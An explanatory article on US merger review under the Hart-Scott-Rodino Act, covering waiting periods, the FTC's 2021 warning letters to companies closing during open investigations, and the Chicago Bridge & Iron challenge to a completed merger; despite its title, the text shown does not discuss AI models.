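# Closing a merger, or releasing an AI model, while the government's review is still open

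## What the end of a merger waiting period settles, and what it leaves open

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share responsibility for merger review, the examination of large company purchases before they take effect. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), the parties to a large enough deal must notify both agencies and then wait, usually 30 days at first, before closing, when ownership passes to the buyer. In 2026 this requirement can apply to deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to slides from a Georgetown University course on merger law (Collins 2026, *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*).

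Unless a court has ordered otherwise, the companies may close the merger without anyone's approval once the waiting period ends, even if investigators are still at work. The end of the waiting period doesn't settle whether the merger is lawful, and the government can sue over it years later.

Before 1976, most companies could merge without telling the government first. FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* says that companies often closed troubling deals before officials had time to study them, and that courts were often unwilling to unwind a merger afterwards. Even when the government won, it took years. The government sued in March 1960 over the merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains, Von's and Shopping Bag, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not order a breakup until 1966. *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2021) quotes Representative Peter Rodino,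 one of the three sponsors the HSR Act is named after, comparing the separation of two merged firms to unscrambling an omelet.

### One deal, by date

Suppose that a buyer and a seller both file complete notifications on Thursday, March 5, 2026. Under the HSR Act's text in the U.S. Code, the waiting period ends on the thirtieth day after the agencies receive the filings. That day is April 4, a Saturday, so the period runs on to the end of Monday, April 6. (Cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares directly, get 15 days.)

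Both agencies read the filings, and if either wants to investigate further, they agree on which of them will do it. According to Collins, the first call from investigators usually comes 7 to 10 days after filing, when up to a third of the waiting period has passed. If the staff need only a few more weeks, they may suggest that the buyer withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period. Otherwise the agency has until April 6 to issue a second request, a demand for more documents and data.

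If the FTC issues a second request on April 6, the companies may not close until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. Compliance is slow because a second request often covers the files of 60 to 120 people. Collins puts the usual time at roughly 8 to 38 weeks. If both companies finish on September 14, 23 weeks after the request, the second wait ends on Wednesday, October 14, and they may close from October 15.

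The agency cannot lengthen that second wait on its own authority, and the companies cannot lengthen it by consent. Only a federal district court can, if a company has failed to comply substantially. But the companies often sign a timing agreement, a contract in which they promise not to close for some time after the waiting period ends, typically 60 days. In the example, that would hold the deal until mid-December, although the statutory wait ended in October. A company that closes during the waiting period faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day. If a company breaks a timing agreement, the agency would have to enforce the contract in court. Collins knows of no company that has broken one.

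Even the expiry date can be disputed, because the second wait starts only when the companies have answered the second request, and the agency may disagree that they have. In the FTC's view, if its staff notify a company that its answer is deficient, the wait never started. Under a contrary reading set out by Collins, the Act lets a company that has not fully complied start the wait by handing over what it has and stating the reasons for the gaps, and an agency that objects must go to a district court.

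The video rental chain Blockbuster took this position in 2005, while bidding for its rival Hollywood Video. It had delivered the equivalent of more than 1,900 boxes of documents when FTC staff called its answer deficient. The FTC sued on March 4 to extend the waiting period, and five days later the two sides agreed to end it on March 21, so no judge decided who was right. Collins was Blockbuster's lawyer, which is a reason for some caution, but the wording of the Act does support the argument.

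### Three ways for the wait to end without a lawsuit

Early termination is the closest thing in the HSR system to clearance, in the sense of a statement by an agency that it has ended its review without objection. (Officials use "clearance" to mean the agreement on which of the two agencies will investigate.) One of the parties has to request early termination. According to the FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024), the agencies grant it only if both have completed their review and decided to take no enforcement action during the waiting period. The FTC then publishes a notice, which under the Act records only that neither agency intends to act within that period.

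The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021 and brought it back in early 2025. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, they granted it eight times, while companies reported almost 7,000 deals. In fiscal 2025, they granted 265 of 911 requests, or 29 percent, compared with the usual 73 to 81 percent before the suspension, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). Part of that gap is probably because the fiscal year began several months before early termination resumed.

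Much more often the waiting period expires. In many of these cases the staff either looked at the deal, found no problem and closed the file, or never opened one. The agency rarely announces this. The law firm Akin (2026) counted two closing statements among the outcomes the agencies announced in 2025.

The period can also expire before the agency finishes its review. The companies then have the same right to close as they would if it had finished, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether it has. The merger notification process is nonpublic by law, and the FTC's *Reporter Resources*, a page for journalists, lists notices of early termination as the only public information about it. The warning letters that the FTC began sending in August 2021 were for companies whose review was still open when the period expired.

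A waiting period is more likely to expire with the investigation still open after the first 30 days than after a second request. An agency that has issued a second request has usually secured a timing agreement, and if it still needs more time, it will generally sue rather than let the deal close. A smaller inquiry, in which the agency didn't think a second request worthwhile, has no timing agreement to delay the closing.

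Companies notified the agencies of 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025, which ended at the end of September 2025. The official count for most purposes is 1,944, which leaves out deals for which the agencies had no power to issue a second request.

| Fiscal 2025 | Deals | Share of 1,944 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial investigation by either agency | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 (20 FTC, 21 DOJ) | 2.1% |

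The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals that year, two of which fell outside the HSR system. They granted early termination to 265 deals and issued second requests for 41. For roughly 1,600 others, less a few that the parties dropped, the waiting period ended without word from the agencies. Nobody in government had seen a problem with the great majority of these. At most a couple of hundred deals a year therefore have open files, but big deals are heavily overrepresented among them. The agencies investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion.

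### Why the government can still sue

Silence from the agencies when the waiting period expires does not protect the companies from a later lawsuit. The HSR Act has a saving clause, 15 U.S.C. 18a(i)(1), which preserves powers that the Act might otherwise seem to cut back. Under that clause, neither action nor inaction by the FTC or DOJ under the HSR Act bars a later case about the same acquisition "at any time" under any other law. Early termination of the waiting period counts as an action, so it gives a company no more legal protection than silence does.

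The legal ground for suing over a merger comes from Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, not from the saving clause. Section 7 forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly", as quoted in the law firm White & Case's client note *Federal Trade Commission's Pre-Consummation Warning Letters Signal New Risk of Closing* (2021). It applies whether or not the parties had to notify the government of the deal, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue under it too.

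The leading decision on late suits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1957), decided 19 years before the HSR Act. Between 1917 and 1919, the chemical company du Pont bought 23 percent of General Motors. The government sued in 1949, arguing that the shares had given du Pont an illegal advantage in selling automotive finishes and fabrics to the carmaker. In 1947, du Pont supplied 68 percent of General Motors' finishes and 38.5 percent of its fabrics.

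Du Pont replied that Section 7 covers the purchase of shares but not the later holding or use of them. The trial judge had concluded that 30 years without a restraint of trade ruled out any reasonable probability of one. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by four votes to two, with three justices taking no part. It held that the government may sue whenever an acquisition threatens to bring about the forbidden effect, and that the test is whether that effect is reasonably probable at the time of the suit. The executives had acted honorably, but a violation of Section 7 requires no intent to restrain trade. The Court repeated the time-of-suit test in 1964.

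Under that test, no review before closing can settle the question permanently, however thorough it is, because officials in the waiting period have to forecast the merger's effects, while a court in a later case looks at the market as it is by then, perhaps with years of evidence. A merger can therefore look harmless when it closes and turn out to be unlawful ten years later, even if nobody made a mistake.

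The HSR Act sets no deadline for antitrust suits, though Congress did set one for suits against certain bank acquisitions approved by the Federal Reserve. Under a separate part of the U.S. Code, anyone bringing an antitrust suit against one of those acquisitions must file before the earliest date the deal could close. Filing suspends the approval unless the court orders otherwise. For other companies, the nearest thing to a time limit is laches, a much weaker constraint under which a court may hold unreasonable delay against the party that sues. White & Case cites a June 2021 ruling in the FTC's case against Facebook, in which the court noted that laches might affect the burden of proof or the remedies in challenges to old mergers.

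### Stopping a closing after expiry

During the waiting period, an agency doesn't have to act to keep the companies apart, because closing would be illegal. After the period expires, neither the FTC nor DOJ can forbid a closing by its own order. According to the FTC's guide to merger review, the parties can then close unless the agency's action results in a court order. To get one, the agency sues in federal district court, asks for a preliminary injunction to hold up the deal while the case goes on, and certifies that the public interest requires the injunction. If the FTC wins the injunction, it has at most 20 days to open its own administrative case on whether the merger is legal.

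Congress chose this limit deliberately. The original House and Senate bills contained "automatic stay" provisions, which would have held up mergers without a judge's decision in each case. In a September 1976 speech that Collins reproduces, Rodino told the House that legislators had removed these provisions because delays of many months might kill most mergers. The European Union, by contrast, has a standstill obligation that bars closing until the regulator decides. An American agency that has run out of time must therefore persuade a judge quickly or let the companies close. If they close, it can still seek a divestiture, a forced sale to restore competition, but as Rodino warned, companies are hard to separate once they have combined.

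### The bargain, and how much of it is law

Wilson, who was an FTC commissioner in 2021, describes the HSR Act as a compromise. Before the Act, companies could merge at will but risked the government later trying to undo the deal. Under the Act, the agencies get advance notice, time and investigative tools, and in exchange they must do their work within fixed periods. Companies give up the freedom to merge when they like, and may spend many months and millions of dollars on a review. In return, they have traditionally received what Wilson calls repose, meaning that once the process is over, they can combine the businesses without expecting a lawsuit. Some companies notify the agencies of deals even when the law does not require it, to get this assurance.

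Wilson's account of the bargain describes practice well, though she was writing against the FTC's new warning letters and had reason to put the companies' side strongly. White & Case cites a survey that found 51 federal challenges to completed mergers over about three decades, brought between three days and eight years after closing. Only 6 were known to involve deals that the companies had to notify. Another 23 involved deals that they did not have to notify, and the survey did not specify for the other 22. Even if all 22 were deals that had to be notified, the total would be 28 challenges in some thirty years, and companies notified more than 22,000 deals in the last ten fiscal years alone.

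Wilson's account of the compromise is much weaker as a description of the law. Wilson calls the compromise "Congressionally-mandated", but also concedes that the agencies may challenge deals that have been through review, though such challenges are "understandably rare". The Act requires companies to notify and wait, but it doesn't promise them repose, and its saving clause suggests the opposite. Companies had repose because the agencies seldom went back to a deal after the waiting period ended, and an agency could abandon that practice without a change in the law.

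## The FTC's warning letters of August 2021

On August 3, 2021, Holly Vedova, the acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, wrote in a blog post that the agency had begun sending form letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time. In each letter, the FTC told the companies that its investigation remained open and that they would be closing at their own risk. In a press release, the FTC added that it might later find such a deal unlawful and seek to undo it.

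The FTC had sent similar warnings before, but according to White & Case, it did so only in the most severe cases, when companies threatened to merge during an open review. A day after the announcement, Noah Phillips, one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners, described the earlier practice the same way in a statement summarized in MLex's *FTC's Phillips concerned 'warning letters' are intended to 'chill legal M&A'* (2021). From August 2021, a company could get a letter without having made such a threat.

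Vedova's post also included a disclaimer, quoted in National Law Review's *FTC's HSR Merger Reviews* (2021), that the FTC had not necessarily found a deal unlawful if it sent a letter, or lawful if it didn't. The second point affects far more companies, since most never get a letter.

### The eight sentences of the sample letter

The FTC published a sample letter with the post, and White & Case reproduces it in full. The FTC begins by reminding the companies' lawyer ("As you know") that the Bureau of Competition has been investigating whether the deal violates Section 7 of the Clayton Act or Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. It then says that the investigation "remains open and ongoing" although the waiting period is about to expire. The first two sentences contain the letter's only factual claims about the particular deal. Those claims could be true for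 some recipients and not others, and much of the later dispute was about whether they were true.

In the third sentence, the FTC warns the companies that if they close before it has finished, they do so "at their own risk". It does not ask them to wait, and it does not say when it expects to finish.

The FTC next states that companies should not read its inaction during the waiting period as a decision that the deal is lawful, and that it cannot make such a decision until it completes the investigation. A company may never hear of a decision, because the FTC rarely announces that it has closed an investigation and nothing in the sample letter commits it to telling the recipient.

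In the sixth sentence, the FTC points out that companies cannot stop an investigation or avoid a lawsuit by closing. In the seventh, citing its "commitment to aggressive enforcement", it says that it may challenge deals before or after closing if they threaten to reduce competition and harm "consumers, workers, and honest businesses". White & Case found "honest businesses" odd because the FTC had generally used the phrase when discussing consumer fraud, and the firm wondered whether the agency now meant to investigate a wider range of harms. It may have, but a form letter cannot widen Section 7, and a court would still ask whether the deal may substantially lessen competition. In the eighth and last sentence, the FTC reserves every available legal action and remedy.

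The letters don't change anyone's legal rights. The companies may still close after the waiting period expires, "whether or not a letter has been issued", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2021) told clients, and the HSR Act's saving clause already preserved the FTC's power to sue later. A letter doesn't extend the waiting period, and the FTC cannot penalize a company for ignoring the letter. Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* likewise notes that the announcement as a whole technically repeated what the law already provided.

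White & Case asks whether a recipient of the letter must preserve its documents indefinitely, since the recipient now knows that a lawsuit is possible. The letter might also weaken a laches defense, because a company that closed after a written warning could hardly claim that the FTC's silence had misled it. A court would probably consider the laches question only if the FTC sued a recipient.

### Whether a surge in filings explains the letters

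Vedova wrote that the reason was a "tidal wave" of filings, which was straining the agency's capacity to investigate deals before the deadlines. Filings in July 2021 were nearly three times those of July 2020, though the earlier month fell in the pandemic slump. Competition Policy International's *FTC Says It Is Struggling To Keep Up with Merger Filings* (2021) gives a steadier comparison, with more than 1,700 notified deals in the first half of 2021 against just over 2,000 in all of 2020. That is an annual rate about 70 percent higher.

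Six days after the announcement, Wilson (2021) replied in *Regarding the Announcement of Pre-Consummation Warning Letters* that the agencies had handled more deals in the past than in the supposed tidal wave. Companies had reported an average of 273 deals a month over the previous twelve months, 24 percent below the 1996 to 2000 average of 359 a month.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FTC. Until 2001, companies had to report deals of $15 million or more, while the threshold in 2021 was $92 million, so the totals for the 1990s include many small deals that would not have been reportable in 2021. Small deals are usually quicker to review. Wilson also saw no sign that DOJ, which receives the same filings as the FTC, was failing to finish on time, and this point is harder to answer. The two agencies divide investigations between them, so a surge could fall more heavily on one, but no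 one at the FTC seems to have argued that this happened.

Wilson suspected that the FTC had quietly begun to distrust more mergers. Under administrations of both parties, she wrote, the agencies had regarded roughly 95 percent of deals as benign or beneficial. Between 2010 and 2019, they issued second requests in only 2.2 to 3.9 percent of reportable deals a year. If the FTC now found even 10 or 15 percent of deals suspect, its staff would fall behind no matter how many filings arrived. She argued that the FTC should ask for more money if Congress had given it too little.

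That November, Phillips and Wilson (2021) went further in *Regarding the Fiscal Year 2020 Hart-Scott Rodino Annual Report to Congress*, arguing that the FTC had stopped making decisions. It had brought 28 merger challenges in fiscal 2020 but only 15 in fiscal 2021, most of them begun before President Biden took office. Lina Khan, FTC chair since June 2021, and her fellow commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter had given the official view in October. In a passage that Phillips and Wilson quote, Khan and Slaughter blamed the merger boom, scant resources and strict deadlines for "concerning deals getting a more cursory review than they warrant". An agency with too few staff for the number of filings would also bring fewer cases, so the drop doesn't settle which side was right.

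Events after the surge are better evidence. If workload was the real reason for the new measures, they should have ended when filings fell. By June 2022, filings had fallen in five of the previous six months, and an interviewer asked Phillips whether the FTC would now restore early termination and drop the letters. He replied "No" and called most of the workload arguments justifications for what people wanted to do anyway (Marx 2022, *Q&A*).

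Phillips was right about early termination. It stayed suspended until 2025, even though companies reported fewer than 4,000 deals in fiscal 2023 and 2024 combined, after more than 3,000 in fiscal 2022 alone. The letters may be different. A person familiar with the FTC's process told Bloomberg in 2024 that the agency was sending fewer of them than at the start, as one would expect if workload had been at least part of the reason for sending them.

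### The charge that some investigations had not begun

Phillips made a more damaging accusation in a 2022 speech, saying that the FTC had by then issued at least 60 letters, including some "where we haven't even begun to conduct an ...". If so, the first two sentences of the letter were false for those recipients. Phillips opposed the policy, but he was a sitting commissioner describing his own agency's work.

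Some support came from outside the agency. The law firm K&L Gates reported in the National Law Review that letters had gone out in deals where the companies had never heard from FTC investigators and knew of no other evidence of a substantive inquiry. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "As you know", though it doesn't prove that there was no inquiry, because staff can study a filing or call customers without contacting the companies.

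Phillips said the FTC was either "wasting staff's time and taxpayer dollars on needless investigation" or misrepresenting its work to the companies. Freshfields' *8th Annual Berkeley Spring Forum on M&A and the Boardroom* (2022) also summarizes his view as a choice between an overstated risk and a wasteful inquiry with no end.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the FTC might set a troubling deal aside while it is busy and return to it when filings drop. Proskauer's *New FTC Leadership Continues to Flex Their Muscles* (2021), a law firm's note mostly critical of the policy, concedes that this triage has some practical appeal. In Proskauer's account, small deals between companies that did not compete got no letter, large deals with obvious problems still got second requests, and the letters went to deals in between. The firm added that the policy would have no effect unless the FTC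 went back to at least one of the deals it had set aside.

Other lawyers doubted that the FTC would ever act on the letters. Kelley Drye's *"Close At Your Own Peril" Letters* (2022) argues that the agency is strongest during the waiting period, when the companies cannot close and want to answer its questions quickly. Once the period expires, the FTC needs new compulsory process (legally enforceable demands) to obtain more documents, and it would have to persuade a court to break up a completed deal that it had earlier let pass. An agency with serious concerns would therefore issue a second request while it still could. The firm advised companies to close as if no letter had come.

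This argument is strong for any deal the FTC had identified as a serious problem. It is weaker for a deal the staff had barely looked at, because they would not yet know whether a second request was worthwhile. A warning makes some sense for such a deal, but that is also when the claim of an "ongoing" investigation is least likely to be accurate.

The FTC's defense of the letters changed. In 2021, Vedova justified them as notices about particular investigations that the staff could not finish. In 2024, the agency's spokesman, Douglas Farrar, compared them to policy statements and to amicus briefs, the arguments that outsiders submit in court cases. He said they gave business "clarity" and a reminder that the FTC stays vigilant after a deal is done. As general statements of the law, the letters were accurate, and on this defense it matters little whether anyone was still investigating. But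 the FTC could have explained the law without writing to individual companies, and it had already published the sample letter for everyone to read.

### What Bloomberg obtained

At first the FTC would not say how many letters it had sent. In June 2022, Nylen (2022), a Bloomberg reporter, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for all the letters issued since July 2021. The FTC refused five days later, saying that disclosure could interfere with its law enforcement. Bloomberg's lawyers appealed, pointing out that these were form letters and that the FTC had told the public not to infer from them whether a deal was legal. They argued that the agency could withhold the letters only if disclosure might interfere with a case that was pending or reasonably anticipated, and that it had shown neither.

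Bloomberg sued in October 2022, and in January 2024 a federal judge ordered the FTC to release the letters. The agency could black out any recipients' names that were not already public. Bloomberg published its story that April, and The Day reprinted it as *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions*.

The FTC sent at least 204 letters between June 2021 and July 2022, so the first went out before the August 2021 announcement. The letters amounted to about 2.6 percent of the more than 7,700 filings it received in that time. Most deals produce two filings, one from the buyer and one from the seller, so 204 letters probably means about 100 deals. In fiscal 2022, the FTC opened in-depth investigations into roughly 24 of about 3,000 deals, or 0.8 percent. The periods don't match exactly, but the FTC seems to have warned three or four times as many deals as it investigated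 in depth.

The released letters named eight recipients in four deals:

| Buyer | Company bought | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermo Fisher Scientific | PPD, clinical research services | $17.4 billion |
| Baxter International | Hill-Rom, medical devices | $10.5 billion |
| Pfizer | Arena Pharmaceuticals | $6.7 billion |
| Clarivate | ProQuest, data provider | not given |

All four deals closed soon after the letters arrived. In March 2022, two days after the date of its letter, Pfizer announced that its deal had closed. It later told Bloomberg that the FTC had let the waiting period expire "following their review", which implied that the review was over. But the FTC had written in the letter that its "review is ongoing and an associated investigation open". Clarivate confirmed that it had received a letter and said it had not heard from the agency since. As of April 2024, the FTC had not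 sought to break up any merger by a company that had received a letter.

These four deals are a poor guide to how a typical recipient behaved. All four buyers were substantial companies that could afford good lawyers and survive a lawsuit. Phillips had argued that the FTC's new merger policies burdened smaller companies most, and a small buyer might have delayed or dropped a deal after a letter. The released letters don't show whether this happened, so it is unknown how much the policy deterred mergers, harmful or not.

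Republicans in Congress were looking into the same letters. In February 2024, the majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee published an interim report on the FTC under Khan. According to The Day, FTC managers had testified that the agency's leaders sent the letters and that investigations did not continue afterwards. On May 16, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, and the chairman of its antitrust subcommittee, Thomas Massie, wrote to Khan and stated flatly that the agency's investigations stop once it has sent what they called the "threat letters" (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). They gave her until May 30 to provide unredacted copies of every letter since June 14, 2021, and internal documents about the policy.

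The testimony came from the FTC's own career employees, and it fits both Clarivate's experience and the absence of lawsuits, though the committee's leaders were political opponents of Khan and a few managers may not have known about every file. Most of these investigations were probably open only in the sense that nobody had formally closed them. A company that delayed its merger because of the letter might then have waited for a review that no one was carrying out.

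### How much the absence of challenges tells a recipient

No challenges in about 100 deals doesn't mean that the risk was zero. A simple calculation shows how large it could have been. Suppose that every deal had the same chance *p* of a challenge and that each case was independent of the others. The probability of no challenges in *n* deals is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

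(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If the FTC sent two letters per deal, *n* is 102 deals and *p* is 2.9 percent. Dividing 3 by *n* gives approximately the same figure. The result depends on the number of letters per deal, which outsiders can only estimate because the FTC blacked out most of the names.

| Letters per deal | Deals | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 204 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 102 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 68 | 4.3% |

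A bound near 3 percent rules out the higher guesses. In October 2021, Proskauer asked its readers to imagine that a letter raised the risk of a later challenge to 10 or 20 percent. If the true risk had been 10 percent, the chance of seeing no challenges in 102 deals would have been about 1 in 46,000. At a risk of 1 percent, that chance would have been 36 percent, so we can't tell from this record whether the risk was small or negligible.

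Apart from the number of deals, the main reason the bound is rough is the short period it covers. By April 2024, between 21 and 34 months had passed since the FTC sent the letters, but the government has sued over completed mergers as late as eight years after closing. The figure therefore bounds the risk of a challenge within two or three years, not over the life of the merged company.

It is also doubtful that the outcomes are independent. The same few commissioners decided whether to sue in every case, so a single decision to leave warned deals alone would leave a hundred mergers unchallenged, and new commissioners could reverse it. The average also hides differences between deals, since a merger between two close competitors that slipped past the staff would carry more risk than the typical deal that received a letter. Any deals that companies abandoned after a letter should not be in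 the count, because the FTC could not challenge a merger that never closed.

Even at the upper bound of 3 percent, the risk would seldom be a reason for a large company to delay closing. If a forced sale would have cost Thermo Fisher a fifth of the $17.4 billion it paid for PPD, the expected loss at that risk is about $104 million, or 0.6 percent of the price. A few months' delay could easily cost more.

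### Whether a buyer must close after a letter

A buyer that has signed a merger agreement must usually close once the agreement's conditions are met, and one standard condition is that the HSR waiting period has ended. K&L Gates warned that a buyer might therefore be "contractually compelled to close" while the FTC was still investigating. Proskauer also wrote that merger documents typically require the buyer to close after the waiting period expires.

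If the companies that notified their deal on March 5, 2026, receive a warning letter on April 6 instead of a second request, the waiting period still ends that night. The condition in the agreement concerns the end of that period, which the letter does not extend. Many agreements also excuse the buyer if a court has forbidden the deal, but a letter from the FTC is not a court order. If the other conditions are met, a buyer that refuses to close because of the letter will probably be in breach.

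The answer could be different if the agreement let the buyer wait while an investigation was open, or withdraw if the government threatened to sue. A letter in which the FTC reserves "any and all available legal actions" might count as a threat, depending on the wording. White & Case advised both sides to check this before a letter arrived.

After the announcement, law firms suggested new terms, and buyers and sellers had opposing interests. Once a deal closes, the seller has its money, and the buyer bears the risk of a lawsuit. K&L Gates noted that if the FTC later wins a divestiture, the buyer may have to sell at "fire sale" prices. It may even have to give up more than it bought if the acquired assets have deteriorated since closing and the FTC wants to create a viable competitor.

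Proskauer suggested that a buyer worried about a borderline deal make the absence of a warning letter a condition of closing, or agree with the seller in advance to give the FTC more time if a letter came. The firm expected sellers to resist such terms or charge for them. Mayer Brown suggested that the buyer also insist on controlling the antitrust strategy, including any response to a letter.

For sellers, K&L Gates proposed a clause requiring the buyer to close soon after the waiting period expired, even if a letter arrived, or failing that, a limit on how long the uncertainty could delay the deal. Because the FTC set no deadline for finishing its investigation, a buyer with an unrestricted right to wait until it ended could delay closing indefinitely.

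The FTC said it might also send letters to companies that had substantially complied with a second request, according to JD Supra's *Antitrust*. These terms would matter even more at that stage, because the deal may already be many months old and the seller may have planned its business around the sale.

### The letters after early termination resumed

No published source establishes whether the FTC still sent warning letters in 2025 or 2026. The clearest statement from that period came from DOJ. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump* quotes Bill Rinner, then a deputy assistant attorney general, as promising that DOJ would no longer send what he called "scarlet" letters. Rinner still accepted their legal point, saying that expiry of the waiting period was not "clearance" or "approval" and that a client who thought otherwise had received poor advice.

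Rinner spoke for DOJ, but the 2021 letters were an FTC policy. In July 2025, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Offers Antitrust Insights From the Administration's First Six Months* (2025) presented his promise and the FTC's return to early termination as signs that both agencies were going back to older practices. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2025), a review of the FTC's merger work published that November, covers early termination and the agency's renewed willingness to settle cases but does not mention the letters.

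The FTC has probably stopped sending these letters routinely. It was already sending fewer in 2024, and the head of its Bureau of Competition, Daniel Guarnera, said in June 2025 that once the agency is confident a merger is lawful, its job is "to get out of the way". But the letters were for mergers on which the FTC had not reached a view. The lack of recent reports isn't good evidence that the letters have ended either, since the FTC sent the earlier ones privately and released them only after a lawsuit.

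## Chicago Bridge: a closing in 2001 with the investigation known to be open

In February 2001, Chicago Bridge & Iron (CB&I), a builder of large steel storage tanks, paid about $84 million for two divisions of its main rival, Pitt-Des Moines (PDM), despite knowing of an open investigation. The FTC sued, twenty years before its warning letters, and CB&I lost. Almost eight years after the purchase, CB&I sold some of its tank business to restore a competitor.

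The early dates come from a footnote in the Fifth Circuit's *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the federal appeals court decision that upheld the FTC's order. CB&I notified the government of the deal on September 12, 2000, so the 30-day waiting period ended around October 12. The FTC told CB&I only afterward that it had begun an investigation. With the waiting period over, only a voluntary promise to delay kept CB&I from closing, and it went ahead on February 7, 2001. It had not yet answered the agency's pending subpoenas, according to the *Brief of Respondent Federal Trade Commission* (2006), the FTC's main filing in the appeal.

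The law firm Sheppard Mullin's note *FTC Rules That Consummated Merger Is Anticompetitive* (2005) says the FTC did not initially investigate when the companies filed. The waiting period therefore passed without an investigation, even though the purchase left one dominant builder where there had been two.

The FTC is both prosecutor and judge in a case like this. Its staff present the case to an administrative law judge, the commissioners who head the agency decide any appeal, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. The administrative hearing alone lasted nine weeks and produced 8,400 pages of testimony.

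| Date | Event | Time since closing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 7, 2001 | CB&I closes the purchase | |
| October 25, 2001 | FTC issues its complaint | 8 months |
| June 2003 | Administrative law judge rules against CB&I | 2 years 4 months |
| December 21, 2004 | Commissioners issue the final order | 3 years 10 months |
| January 25, 2008 | Fifth Circuit upholds the order | 6 years 11 months |
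| December 20, 2008 | CB&I completes the sale to a new owner | 7 years 10 months |

The FTC took about eight months to sue after the closing, and that was the shortest stage. Its own proceedings took another three years and two months, and the appeal took about as long again. (The Fifth Circuit replaced its January opinion with a new one in July 2008, but the result was the same.)

CB&I suggested in its appeal that the FTC had sued too late and called challenges to completed mergers unusual. The FTC replied by quoting the HSR Act's saving clause. The court upheld the order without addressing the timing complaint.

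### Four products and two main builders

The case concerned four products, and the FTC treated each as a separate American market. The largest were tanks for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which hold 2.5 to 42 million gallons at about −260°F. Their inner walls are made of a special nickel steel that stays tough in extreme cold and is hard to weld. A second kind of tank stores liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), and a third stores liquid nitrogen, oxygen or argon. The fourth product was the thermal vacuum chamber, in which aerospace companies test satellites under simulated space conditions.

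CB&I and PDM were the only companies that built LNG tanks in the United States between 1990 and the merger. They won 9 of the 11 LPG projects in that period. No one else had built a large thermal vacuum chamber on site in the country since 1960. Their one substantial competitor in the market for nitrogen, oxygen and argon tanks, Graver Tank, went out of business in 2001. CB&I conceded that the two companies had been the dominant suppliers of all four products.

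To measure how concentrated a market is, the agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

CB&I and PDM together had built 72.8 percent of the nitrogen, oxygen and argon tanks since 1990, and Graver had built 23.3 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 5,843, close to the concentration index of 5,845 that the FTC calculated for the market after the merger. Under their guidelines at the time, the agencies presumed harm if a merger raised the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800.

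| Product | Typical price | HHI after the merger | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LNG tanks | $35–50 million | 10,000 | 4,956 |
| LPG tanks | about $5 million | 8,380 | 3,911 |
| Nitrogen, oxygen and argon tanks | $0.5–1.5 million | 5,845 | 2,635 |
| Thermal vacuum chambers | not given | 10,000 | 4,999 |

These figures are weak because customers seldom buy such tanks. The administrative law judge refused to rely on the index because a single order could change a year's market shares completely. The commissioners instead averaged the shares over eleven years, and the Fifth Circuit accepted this approach for three of the products. It rejected the index for thermal vacuum chambers because the data consisted of one project and one proposal.

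The case would have been strong even without the index. Customers testified that they had no other supplier for LNG tanks. In their internal documents, CB&I and PDM focused almost exclusively on each other, and their planning papers predicted that the merged company would "dominate" the markets.

### Why new competitors did not save the deal

CB&I's main defense was that other companies were entering three of the four markets and would keep its prices down. An increase in concentration creates only a presumption of harm, which a company can rebut by showing that the market shares give a misleading picture of future competition. CB&I did not claim that the merger would make tanks cheaper to build.

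For LNG tanks, CB&I pointed to three joint ventures between foreign tank builders and American construction firms. None had built an LNG tank in the United States or won an order by the time of the trial. By then, CB&I had won six LNG contracts without a competing bid.

The commissioners saw three obstacles for newcomers. Customers wanted a builder with an American track record, and some had not heard of the new bidders. They also wanted help getting the approval that LNG projects need from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. And CB&I controlled many of the experienced supervisors and crews, who used welding methods the company had developed. A new bidder with enough money could have bought equipment quickly, but it would have needed years to build that experience.

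The evidence for CB&I improved after the trial. Demand for LNG tanks rose, and in February 2005 the company asked the commissioners to reconsider because four LNG projects had gone to other firms. The commissioners answered that much of this evidence was not new and that a few lost orders did not prove anyone had replaced PDM. The Fifth Circuit also looked at the projects, although it doubted that it could properly consider them. Some of the awards were for whole LNG terminals, with the tank work still to be subcontracted. The court found only one order, for tanks at the Sabine Pass terminal, that CB&I had possibly lost on the merits.

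More broadly, the court discounted such evidence because a company on trial could decline to bid for a while, or demand harsh terms, so that rivals would win a few orders and the market would look competitive. The court did not require proof that CB&I had done this, only that it could have.

This rule is sensible, but it is hard on a buyer that closes at risk. Under the *du Pont* test, evidence from the years after closing can count against the buyer, but favorable evidence counts for little if the buyer could have influenced it. CB&I therefore could not expect to win the case by behaving well after the merger.

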